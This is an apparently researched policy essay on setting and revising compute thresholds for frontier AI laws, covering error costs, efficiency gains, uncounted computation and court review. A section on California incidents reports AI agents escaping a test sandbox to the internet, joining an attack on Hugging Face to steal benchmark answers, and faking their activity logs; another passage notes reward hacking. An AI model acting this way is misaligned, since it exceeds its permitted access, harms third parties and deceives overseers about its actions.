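The general thresholds look reversed. Heim and Koessler advise that, all else equal, a stricter duty should have a higher threshold. This follows from the cost rule, since a stricter duty makes each needless inclusion more burdensome and so raises p*. Yet the EU attached fairly heavy duties to 10^25, while the Biden order attached mainly reporting duties to 10^26. European legislators may have worried more about missing a dangerous model, or may have expected companies to use their right to contest the presumption, which reduces the burden of a needless inclusion, or perhaps nobody made the comparison.

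A legislature could have chosen between the two existing thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, with little theory. If models are evenly spread between them, the lower threshold is better under theory A when missing one dangerous model is worse than needlessly including 6.6 harmless ones, and under theory B when it is worse than including 7.2. Legislators who held either theory would only have had to ask whether missing one dangerous model is worse than examining about seven harmless ones. The figure of seven depends on where the invented curves cross, but real forecasts would give the same kind of figure, and legislators could debate it openly.

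### Why a ban tolerates less error

A needless ban does far more harm than a needless examination, because it prevents everything useful the model would have done. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, whom KSL also quotes, asked what would happen if 10^26 turned out to be the size of model needed to cure cancer.

Suppose the loss is 10 units from a miss, 1 from a needless examination, and 20 from a needless ban. For the examination, p* is 0.09, and theories A and B give thresholds of 10^25.3 and 10^25.2. For the ban, p* is 0.67, and they give 10^26.8 and 10^28.2. The examination thresholds are close enough that the regulator can order examinations without choosing between the theories, but the ban thresholds differ by a factor of more than twenty. Banning a harmless model also causes twenty times the loss of examining one, and nobody can correct the mistake later by testing the model, because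 it was never trained.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) similarly argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Some people who do want a compute limit set it well above the level that triggers scrutiny. In *Keep the Future Human*, for example, Aguirre would require developers to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP and would forbid those above 10^27.

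Supporters of a ban can reply that a needless ban does far less harm than human extinction. That makes M enormous, and the cost rule then produces strangely low thresholds. If a miss is a million times as bad as a needless ban, the threshold falls to 10^19.6 FLOP under theory A and 10^13.7 FLOP under theory B. An ordinary laptop can reach theory B's threshold in about a minute. At such low probabilities, the threshold depends entirely on the far ends of the curves, which forecasters have no way to check. Pindyck found a similar problem with estimates of climate damage at 6 degrees of warming.

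The size of the harm is a good reason to take small probabilities seriously, but it isn't enough to set a threshold. Supporters of a ban also need evidence of where the danger becomes negligible, such as tests showing that models below a certain size can't carry out the steps of an attack.

### Whether anyone knows the costs

Critics can fairly object that the costs are as uncertain as the forecast, so the cost rule only replaces one guess with two. Jeffrey partly answers this by pointing out that a decision between two actions depends only on ratios. A regulator doesn't need to put a price on a cyberattack or an audit, as long as it can say roughly how many needless audits it would accept to avoid one missed model.

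But if a regulator gets the ratio wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold moves by a factor of 14 under theory A and 200 under theory B. If danger rose more abruptly with compute, as in p = logistic(10(x − 26.5)), the same error would move the threshold by a factor of only 1.7. Uncertainty about the ratio therefore matters most when compute is a weak guide to danger, which is what people who doubt the theory believe.

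Despite the objection, legislators should still state how bad they consider a miss relative to a needless inclusion, because every threshold implies some ratio between the two. Under theory A, 10^25 is the best threshold if a miss is as bad as 20 needless inclusions, and 10^26 is best if a miss is as bad as 2.7. Under theory B, the ratios are 12 and 4.5. A legislator who finds the implied ratio absurd has reason to doubt the threshold or the theory.

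A range is often enough to choose a threshold. If everyone involved accepts that a miss is as bad as somewhere between 10 and 100 needless inclusions, then 10^25 is a better choice than 10^26 under both theories. A range of 2 to 100 doesn't settle the choice, and the regulator should then publish the disagreement instead of hiding it in the forecast.

Regulators in other industries already make judgements like these in public. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. To set such limits for AI, someone has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safety measures should count,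 and choose how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with their own limits, but they think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them.

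## Keeping the threshold accurate after adoption

A threshold that is right when a legislature adopts it can be badly wrong two years later. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Developers also move computation into kinds of work that the law doesn't count, and some may build models differently because of the threshold. Lawmakers in Europe and California expected at least some of these changes and provided for revision, but neither jurisdiction had changed its threshold by the summer of 2026.

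### How fast better algorithms move the line

The eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 is a gain of 2.8 times a year. A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025), puts the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP will take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The compute needed drops below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months, compared with 27 months at the older rate.

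Regulators also need time to put a new threshold into force, and the old one becomes more outdated in the meantime. The table shows how far out of date a threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability is just before its replacement takes effect.

| Time between reviews | Time from review to new number | Too high by, at 2.8× a year | Too high by, at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 2.2× | 3.8× |
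| 1 year | 6 months | 4.8× | 15× |
| 1 year | 1 year | 8× | 36× |
| 3 years | 1 year | 64× | 1,300× |

A regulator can remove much of this error by setting the threshold for the middle of the period when it will apply. With yearly reviews and a six-month delay, a number calculated in January 2027 applies from July 2027 to July 2028. If the regulator divides that number by six, to suit January 2028, the threshold starts 2.4 times too low and ends 2.4 times too high, instead of 15 times too high.

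This works only if the estimate of g is roughly right. The estimate is an average over many models and benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, so six may already be too low for the leading companies.

### Why one number can fail in both directions

Training budgets are growing as efficiency improves, so a regulator can't keep the threshold accurate just by lowering it. Larger budgets bring more models above the line, including some from developers who use their compute badly.

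A legislature might adopt a threshold of 10^26 FLOP when a certain dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP to train, leaving a tenfold margin. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, then two years later a developer using the latest methods could get as much from 5 × 10^25 FLOP as the old methods got from 1.8 × 10^27. Its model would have the dangerous ability, but the law wouldn't cover it. The law would cover a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP on the old methods, even though that model would fall well short of the ability.

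Lowering the threshold would cover the efficient developer's model but also more harmless ones, while raising it would exempt the wasteful developer's model but also more dangerous ones. This tradeoff helps explain why recommendations have gone in opposite directions. In 2025, Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because the lower number covered too many models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has wanted the United States to lower its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 because the higher number covers too few.

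### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's case rests partly on its own figures. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. A model below that number isn't a "frontier model" under California's SB 53, so the law doesn't require its developer to release a transparency report with it. Anthropic publishes safety documents anyway, but a less careful company could release an equally capable model without them.

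The sixfold estimate makes the disclosure less surprising. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would match one trained with about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP using the methods of late 2024. Anyone who estimated a model's compute from its abilities, assuming the older methods, would have guessed far too high.

McCandlish still called compute an important foundation of AI research and development, but he asked regulators to consider a model's actual capabilities and the pace of AI-assisted research as well as the size of a training run. These views are compatible because a company needs compute for the experiments in which it discovers better algorithms, and the thresholds mostly leave those experiments out. A laboratory with a lot of computing power could therefore lead the field with fairly small final training runs. If that is happening, a company's total compute may be a better warning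 than the compute used to train any one of its models.

### Computation the law doesn't count

Epoch AI, in an essay with writers from Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter, argues that updating the compute threshold won't be enough, because developers now get much of their progress from sources other than pretraining. An update would be enough if they had only become better at pretraining, which accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act.

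Some of that progress comes from reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems at length. The laws do count it, but they count each operation equally. OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI thinks was probably GPT-4o with reasoning training, scored 77 percent on a test of difficult science questions when it was allowed to think for longest, against 48 percent for GPT-4o. On hard competition mathematics it scored 95 percent against 50. The extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and Epoch AI believes that spending the same amount on more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. (Part of the gain came from the longer thinking, which no law counts as training.)

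A regulator might respond by giving reasoning training more weight:

weighted compute = pretraining + w × reasoning training

A model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 6 × 10^23 of reasoning training has a weighted total of 9 × 10^24 if w is 5, which is below the European threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 if w is 10, which is above it. Nobody knows the right value of w, which probably varies with the quality of the underlying model. To set w, the regulator would have to take a position on how each kind of computation produces capability, the part of the theory it most wanted to avoid.

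Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", including the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible answer, is harder still. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the compute. If a teacher took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and its student 5 × 10^24, a law that counts only the student's training run counts about 6 percent of the computation behind it. But if the law counted the teacher in full, a company that distilled ten students from that teacher would have ten models above the threshold, and the smallest might barely be able to hold a conversation.

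Developers also use other models to write training data. In an extreme case, generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of its pretraining budget. The EU counts this compute, at least when the data are private, but President Biden's order did not. Moonshot went further with Kimi K2, using models to create whole practice environments with tasks, tools and marking schemes, and no current rule makes clear how to count that. Reward models are another omission. OpenAI's researchers gave them and a "universal verifier" much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

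Tools make a model more capable without additional training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other software. Counting training compute more carefully won't capture this gain, so a regulator has to test models with the tools people will use.

Epoch AI still considers compute useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. This is reasonable, but it depends on uncounted work, such as distillation and reinforcement learning, staying roughly in proportion to counted work. If the companies that do the most uncounted work continue to have the largest counted totals, compute will still identify the right companies, even as it becomes worse at ranking their models.

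### When developers respond to the rule

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them for control, which became known as Goodhart's law. He was writing about monetary policy, where a measure of the money supply might predict spending well until the central bank began to target that measure and banks changed their behaviour.

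*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), by the economist Robert Lucas, gives a more general explanation, which economists call the Lucas critique. A pattern in past data reflects decisions people made under the old rules. When the rules change, people make different decisions, so a government can't use the old pattern to predict what its new policy will do. Until 2023, developers chose how much compute to use based on performance and cost, and the correlation between compute and capability comes largely from those choices. A developer close to a legal threshold has a new reason to use less of whatever counts toward it.

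IT之家 reports that Jared Kaplan made this argument against limiting pretraining loss, which he thinks developers could easily manipulate. He also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with flawed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue goals its developers didn't intend. The rule would then make models more dangerous in one respect even though the number it limits looked better.

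Where good data exist, it is easy to see firms staying below a threshold to avoid legal duties. French firms take on additional duties when they reach 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that unusually many stop just short of that size. An AI regulator could look for the same pattern. If developers aren't responding to the law, about as many models should fall within a factor of two below the threshold as within a factor of two above it. In that case, the chance that at least nine of ten such models would fall below is about 1 percent. The chance for at least eight of ten is about 5 percent, so that result would be much weaker evidence of a response. The regulator can only run this test if developers below the threshold also report their compute totals, which is a good reason for a very light reporting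 duty that starts well below the main one.

So far, the incentive to avoid the threshold looks small for most developers. Publishing a report costs little compared with a training run above 10^26 FLOP, which costs more than $100 million, and companies want efficient algorithms regardless of the law. Anthropic's figures aren't evidence of avoidance, since the company is asking for a threshold that would cover more of its models. Better algorithms and uncounted computation probably explain most of the decline in accuracy so far. A cap on training would create a much stronger incentive, so a regulator shouldn't assume that developers would respond to it as they have to a reporting duty.

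### Incidents that fell outside California's law

McCandlish blamed the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. State officials gave a different reason, which affects what needs fixing.

According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI's agents exploited a software flaw to gain access to the internet during an internal test in the summer of 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, meaning the definition of a reportable incident. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a loss of control counts only if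 it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can count even if nobody is hurt, and these agents faked parts of their activity logs, but Mission Local notes that the law covers incidents outside an evaluation.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 alone would therefore not have made the attack reportable. The model may also have been below 10^26, in which case California would have had to change both the threshold and the definition.

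In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for changes to the definition. His order told state agencies to recommend how to bring "a range of loss-of-control incidents" into the reporting rules, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting review came out on 18 November. Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours says in the podcast *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that, under its proposals, companies would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, and the deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two.

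None of the recommendations highlighted in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would change the 10^26 threshold. The announcement proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies", which might make the threshold less important. Wiblin, however, describes those standards as binding every large frontier company. The legislature will have to decide which companies the standards cover.

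The review also shifts attention from the model to the company. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists a duty to disclose the compute that developers use to automate AI development. Wiblin says companies would report quarterly how they divide their compute, and that the state could cap the share used by AI systems doing AI research. These reports would reveal much of the experimental work that a count of training compute leaves out.

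A cap on the share of compute that a company uses for automated AI research would be easier to defeat than a reporting duty. Wiblin points out that the law must define AI research so that companies can't evade it by relabeling their work. A company could also expand its automated research without increasing the share. If it keeps automated research at 20 percent of its compute and quadruples the total, it does four times as much automated research.

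### Correcting mistakes one model at a time

The EU's AI Act allows officials to correct some mistakes without changing the threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that a model will cross it. It can then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer of a large but weak model, such as Llama 3.1 405B in the capability ranking by Hobbhahn and colleagues, would have grounds for this argument. If the Commission rejects it, the provider can ask for another assessment after six months, but needs new reasons.

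This rebuttable presumption deals only with needless inclusions, because no provider will contest its own model's exclusion. To cover models that the threshold misses, the Commission can designate a model below it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. DeepSeek-V3 would have been an obvious candidate because its weights and training figures were public.

Designation works less well when the model is secret. A provider below 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to notify the Commission, so officials may not know there is a model to designate. Each designation also takes staff time. If better algorithms put thirty capable models below the threshold in one year, the Commission would do better to lower the threshold than to designate each model individually.

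California has no comparable way to correct a mistake about one model. Until legislators amend the statute, it will cover weak models above 10^26 operations and exempt strong ones below it. This makes the law more predictable for companies, but it also makes an accurate threshold more important.

### Who may change the number

The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law without the full legislative process. The Commission is supposed to do this when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three.

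The Commission kept the threshold at 10^25 in its 2025 guidelines. It also commissioned the Joint Research Centre's six studies, but the official text still gave the same figure in July 2026. Some of the delay may come from honest disagreement about whether to raise the threshold to limit the Commission's workload or lower it to cover efficient models.

The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a similar power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly's analysis (2025). The enacted law instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and legislators decide whether to act on them. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them,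 and whether outsiders could check this.

Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed for updating, but the legislative calendar makes updates slow. Wiblin notes that a California law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. If the department recommended the right number on 1 January 2027, it would be six times too high by the time it applied, at Ho and colleagues' rate. Legislators can act faster with an urgency measure, which needs two-thirds of both houses, or in a special session, where a simple majority is enough but the law takes effect about three months after the session ends.

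One good reason to keep the decision with elected legislators is to avoid giving an official unlimited power over the threshold. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would adopt much of the California and New York approach and permanently override state rules. An early critic complained that the regulator could move the bill's thresholds and use them against developers who release their models openly. Zvi dismisses this complaint because a law that could never restrict an open model could not deal with a catastrophic risk from one. But the worry about unlimited power is still fair, whoever the official is.

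A legislature could address this by limiting the regulator's power to move the threshold. It might allow changes of no more than a factor of ten in either direction each year, and only after the regulator publishes test results that support the change. Those results would also give a court something to review. A limit of a factor of ten would let the threshold keep up with sixfold gains, while a factor of two would be too small.

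### Numbers that move by themselves

Legislators can write a formula into the law so that the threshold changes without officials having to act. One option is to cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26. If the largest run a year later used 4 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 4 × 10^26.

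This suits a law that targets the most advanced models, as the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities does. It fits poorly with a law that targets a particular danger, because a model that could help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous after a competitor trains a larger one. Each year, the threshold rises fourfold while the compute needed for a fixed ability falls sixfold, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of 24.

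The formula also needs a reliable figure for the largest run. If the estimate were ten times too high, the threshold would be too, so the regulator would need confidential reports from developers.

For a fixed danger, legislators could write a falling threshold into the law, such as one that starts at 10^26 FLOP and drops to a sixth of its previous level each year, so that developers would know it years ahead. But if developers release about 15 models a year in each tenfold band of compute, as Kumar and Manning's figures suggest, every sixfold cut adds about 12 models a year to those the regulator must examine, on top of the nine or so that growing budgets add. In less than four years the threshold would reach 10^23 FLOP, the EU's dividing line for general-purpose models of any kind. If an ability comes to need that little compute, a regulator can no longer control it by examining a few large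 models, and lowering the threshold further only delays the need for other protections.

An expiry date forces legislators to review the threshold, but it also gives an advantage to whichever side prefers the outcome if no agreement is reached. Opponents of regulation could refuse to agree on a new threshold and let the old one lapse. If the threshold were automatically lowered instead, supporters of regulation would have the same reason to refuse. A temporary extension, with the regulator required to publish its latest test results, would put pressure on both sides.

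Revision triggers make the review depend on evidence instead of the calendar. Bank supervisors do this with value-at-risk models, where enough exceptions raise a bank's capital requirement. An AI regulator might test 30 randomly chosen models below the threshold each year and promise to propose a lower threshold if three or more have a dangerous ability. If only 2 percent of the models below the threshold are dangerous, this would raise a false alarm about once in 45 years. If 20 percent are dangerous, the regulator would have a 96 percent chance of noticing in the first year. At 10 percent, the chance is only 59 percent, so it might need two years.

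The regulator should choose the trigger before seeing any results, as with an error tolerance. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and they treat which companies to cover as a choice California still has to make. But if a law collects evidence only from companies above its threshold, regulators will learn very little from it about the models it misses.

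### The proposal to use 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and called the bill's 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than most of its competitors and so has more models between the two thresholds. He said the change might therefore affect Anthropic more, which he considers reasonable.

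EconoTimes reports that David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, objects that a threshold so far below the leading models would cover developers of much less capable systems. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small firms and independent developers can, so a safety rule could protect the companies it was meant to control.

This objection depends on what "large developers" means. If the law kept a revenue test like California's $500 million, small firms would be exempt from the expensive duties at 10^25 FLOP, as they are at 10^26. California's lighter duties apply to anyone who trains a frontier model, whatever their revenue. At the chip prices used earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million to $17 million. A company that can spend that much on one model can probably afford to publish a report about it and tell the state about serious incidents. It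 might not be able to afford yearly audits, so Sacks would have a much better case if Congress required them of every developer above the lower threshold.

His comparison with the leading models is less convincing. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP may be far behind today's best and still be very capable. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would match a model trained with 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP using the methods of two years earlier. In July 2024, no developer had officially reported a run above 10^26. Legislators who chose 10^26 because they feared models of that size should want to examine models at 10^25 now.

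The two invented theories of danger from the discussion of costs show roughly how much the case for the lower threshold, 10^25, strengthens over time. With the original curves, 10^25 was the better choice if missing one dangerous model was worse than needlessly including about seven harmless ones. After one year of sixfold gains, both curves shift toward smaller models, and that number of harmless models drops to 1.5 under theory A and 3.3 under theory B. A legislator who cares quite a lot about burdens on small companies could therefore still prefer 10^25.

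The 10^25 threshold should not be permanent, because the same arithmetic that supports it in 2026 will make it about as outdated by early 2028 as 10^26 is now. Kaplan suggests combining capability benchmarks with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies, instead of relying on any single number. He would also have companies wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. The expert report that preceded SB 53 recommended a similar mix of criteria for the law's scope. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the report preferred adaptable thresholds that also account for benchmark results and the number of commercial users.

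### Warning signs

Changing the threshold is the right response to only some of these problems. If the definition is bad or the measure has stopped working, lowering the threshold will add to the regulator's workload without fixing the problem.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more of 30 randomly chosen models below the threshold have a dangerous ability | Better algorithms | Designate those models where the law allows it, and lower the threshold |
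| Most models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, and few below it are dangerous | Larger training budgets | Accept well-supported rebuttals, and raise the threshold |
| Many harmless models above the threshold and many dangerous ones below it | Developers differ widely in efficiency | Keep compute as a first filter and add a capability test |
| Models tested above and below the threshold are dangerous equally often | Compute no longer identifies the right models | Replace the measure |
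| Far more models just below the threshold than just above it | Developers are responding to the rule | Check the reported totals, and test the models in that range |
| Distillation, synthetic data or reward models take a growing share of compute | Capability is coming from work the law doesn't count | Revise the counting rules, and collect company-wide figures |
| A serious incident that nobody had to report | The definition of an incident, the threshold, or both | Find out which one excluded it before changing either |
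| Efficiency is growing faster than the regulator assumed | The threshold is ageing faster than planned | Bring the next review forward |

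## Justifying the threshold to courts and the public

A developer whose model lands just above a threshold has a reason to sue, and its lawyers will probably quote researchers who doubt scaling laws. Judges will ask whether whoever set the number had the power to do so and gave adequate reasons, not whether those researchers are right. An agency has to defend the model behind its threshold in some detail, whereas an American legislature hardly has to defend a number at all. A lawful threshold can still be unfair to the people it restricts, so a regulator needs reasons that would satisfy the public as well as a court.

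### When a model doesn't fit

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American judges strike down an agency's rule if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which usually means that the agency ignored something important or gave reasons that don't support what it did. The clearest application of this standard to models is *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies.

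The EPA had to decide which of 189 air pollutants were high-risk even in small quantities. It modelled a single generic pollutant, a gas at 20 °C that leaves a 10-metre chimney at ten tons a year, and predicted a concentration of 5.02 micrograms per cubic metre nearby. A pollutant went on the high-risk list if this predicted concentration was at least ten times the level people can breathe for a lifetime without harm. Because the prediction was the same for all 189 pollutants, the model amounted to a threshold that made any pollutant with a safe level below about 0.5 micrograms per cubic metre high-risk. That included MDI, a chemical used to make polyurethane foam, which had a safe level of 0.05.

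The manufacturers pointed out that MDI is a solid at 20 °C, hardly evaporates, and spreads as fine particles. The EPA agreed that it was a solid but replied, without evidence, that factories probably released it at higher temperatures. MDI is still a solid at 37 °C. The judges struck down the listing because they found no rational relationship "between the model and the molecule" and because the health effect behind the safe level was minor.

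The court quoted Milton Friedman's essay on unrealistic assumptions and held that a model should normally be judged by whether its results are useful, not whether its assumptions are accurate. The EPA didn't have to justify the model again for every chemical. But the more rigidly an agency applies a model, the more closely the court will look at evidence that it doesn't fit a particular company. The EPA had originally planned a "reality check" that would have listed a pollutant only if at least one plant actually released more than ten tons a year, but had then dropped it.

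An agency's compute threshold would be a generic model of the same kind. Suppose the agency treats every model above 10^25 FLOP as highly capable, and a company shows that its model can only translate between languages. If the agency will consider the company's test results and make an exception, a court will probably leave the threshold alone. If it refuses, the company is in much the same position as the makers of MDI. A rebuttable presumption like the EU's therefore protects the regulator as well as the developer.

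Courts give regulators a fair amount of freedom in choosing the exact number. The case-law service Syfert quotes another 1994 D.C. Circuit ruling, *Leather Industries v. EPA*, in which the judges said they would leave line-drawing to the agency unless its choice looked irrational. But they also threw out the EPA's limit on selenium because the agency "may not engage in sheer guesswork". A regulator would therefore face little legal risk in choosing 10^25 over 2 × 10^25, but it would need to be able to explain why it hadn't chosen 10^23 or 10^27.

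### Answering the critics in time

In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), the D.C. Circuit said the EPA's analysis had to be reasonable but didn't have to be impeccable. The EPA had limited the lead in small refiners' petrol to 1.10 grams per leaded gallon from July 1983. The judges upheld this permanent limit, although they complained that in places they had to search for "scraps of hard data".

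The temporary limit failed that test. The EPA had called it a slight decrease from the 2.17 grams that small refiners were using on average, but that average included companies that only blend petrol and three refineries that weren't small. The refiners calculated that the right figure was 2.50 grams, which made the decrease 24 percent rather than 12, and the EPA never answered them. The EPA had also assumed that refiners who couldn't comply would buy credits from others, but the market for those credits would have had to form in two days. Nobody could point this out beforehand because the EPA hadn't warned anyone that a strict temporary limit was coming.

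The EPA also added consultants' studies to its evidence in the last two days of the public comment period and again after it closed. The judges called this "highly improper", though they kept the permanent limit because they found enough support for it elsewhere. AI regulators will be tempted to do the same, since the best evidence about AI is often only a few weeks old. The lawful solution is to publish the new data and reopen comments, even if only for a couple of weeks.

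An agency must also say whether its calculation still works if the facts behind it change. In 2024 the US Supreme Court suspended an EPA plan to reduce air pollution that drifts across state lines. The EPA had calculated which pollution controls were cost-effective for 23 states, and the court found that the agency hadn't properly answered commenters who asked what would happen if some of those states dropped out. An AI agency that derived its threshold from tests of language models should expect somebody to ask whether the threshold also works for image generators.

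### An uncertain assumption with a limited job

The most useful precedent for a regulator with doubts is the Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule had told reactor licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed in an underground salt bed, would never leak. The Commission admitted that this "zero release" assumption was uncertain, since a geological fault, a meteor or careless drilling could let water in. An appeals court struck down the rule because it kept those uncertainties from affecting licensing decisions.

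The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by 8 votes to 0, for three main reasons. The Commission used the assumption only to estimate the environmental cost of running a reactor, and had separate programmes for choosing a waste site. It had offset the assumption with a pessimistic one, that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site. It was also making a prediction "at the frontiers of science", where judges should generally be at their most deferential.

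AI companies and agencies will argue about the third reason, but it may not matter much. The legal scholar Elliott (2021) argues that the court didn't need the passage to reach its result, and that no court has explained how this "most deferential" review differs from ordinary review, which is already limited. An agency has more control over the other two reasons. It can state in the rule that the threshold only selects models for examination. It can also balance a doubtful assumption with a cautious one, for example by counting a teacher model's compute toward its student's total if it isn't sure how much capability the student gains through distillation.

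American agencies have had less room to interpret their own powers since 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and the judges in the MDI case relied on it to hold that the EPA could use a model at all. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute permits, though they still defer to agencies on technical facts. Congress would therefore be wise to say explicitly that a regulator may set thresholds by compute and may change them. An agency that inferred this power from a general duty to protect the public might lose on the question of its authority before the court considered scaling.

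Many uses of a forecast never reach a court. McGarity and Wagner's *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* surveyed thirty years of lawsuits over the EPA's models and found that judges have traditionally not reviewed internal uses, such as setting priorities and allocating staff. People can normally sue only over a final action that has direct consequences for them. The tobacco industry's challenge to the EPA's assessment of the risks of second-hand smoke failed because the EPA had no power to regulate indoor air, so the assessment was not such an action. An AI agency can therefore use almost any forecast to decide how many evaluators to hire, but it has to be able to defend its threshold once it fines a company for failing to report a model.

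### European tests

A developer in Europe could ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision rejecting its claim that a model poses no systemic risk. On technical questions, the judges look for a "manifest error of assessment", a mistake serious enough to make the institution's conclusion implausible. They also apply the principle of proportionality: a measure must suit its purpose, and its burdens must be no greater than necessary and in proportion to its aims. But where an institution has broad discretion, they will annul a measure as disproportionate only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

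The leading case on acting under scientific uncertainty is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make livestock grow faster. In 1998 the Council of the EU banned this use because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. Its scientific committee had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. Pfizer argued that the Council had acted without evidence of real danger.

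The judges upheld the ban under the precautionary principle, which allows public authorities to act before scientists have established how real or serious a risk is. But they held that an authority can't act on a purely hypothetical risk and must first get as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. It may depart from its expert committee's opinion only for specific reasons of at least comparable scientific quality. The Council had such reasons, because it drew on parts of the committee's own analysis and on reports from other expert bodies.

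Under *Pfizer*, the European Commission could lower its AI threshold because tests showed that smaller models could help with attacks, without waiting for an attack. It probably couldn't do so based only on speculation about what such models might do. If the AI Act's scientific panel advised keeping the threshold at 10^25, the Commission could still lower it, but would have to answer the panel on scientific grounds rather than simply invoke caution. Proportionality would matter more for a ban, since a developer could argue that compulsory testing would be less restrictive and might provide most of the same protection.

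### Numbers that legislators choose

California's threshold of 10^26 operations doesn't have to pass the test in the MDI case, because the legislature wrote it into the statute. American judges uphold ordinary economic legislation if they can imagine a rational basis for it. In a 1993 case about cable television, *FCC v. Beach Communications*, the Supreme Court held that legislators may act on rational speculation without evidence, and that they have to draw a line somewhere. A legislator can vote for 10^26 because it is a round number or because both sides could accept it.

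An agency can't give that reason. Voters can remove legislators, but agency officials use power that legislators delegated to them for a stated purpose, and judges check that they use it for that purpose. An incompletely theorized agreement is therefore a good basis for a statute but a poor one for a regulation. Putting the number in the statute is legally safer, but it makes the number slower to correct.

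Courts review a statute more closely if it restricts a constitutional right. Laws that make companies publish reports are the most likely example, because American courts treat compelled publication as a question of free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer might bring a similar challenge to a law that makes it publish its views on catastrophic risk. The state would then have to justify requiring the reports, and evidence about which models are dangerous would become relevant.

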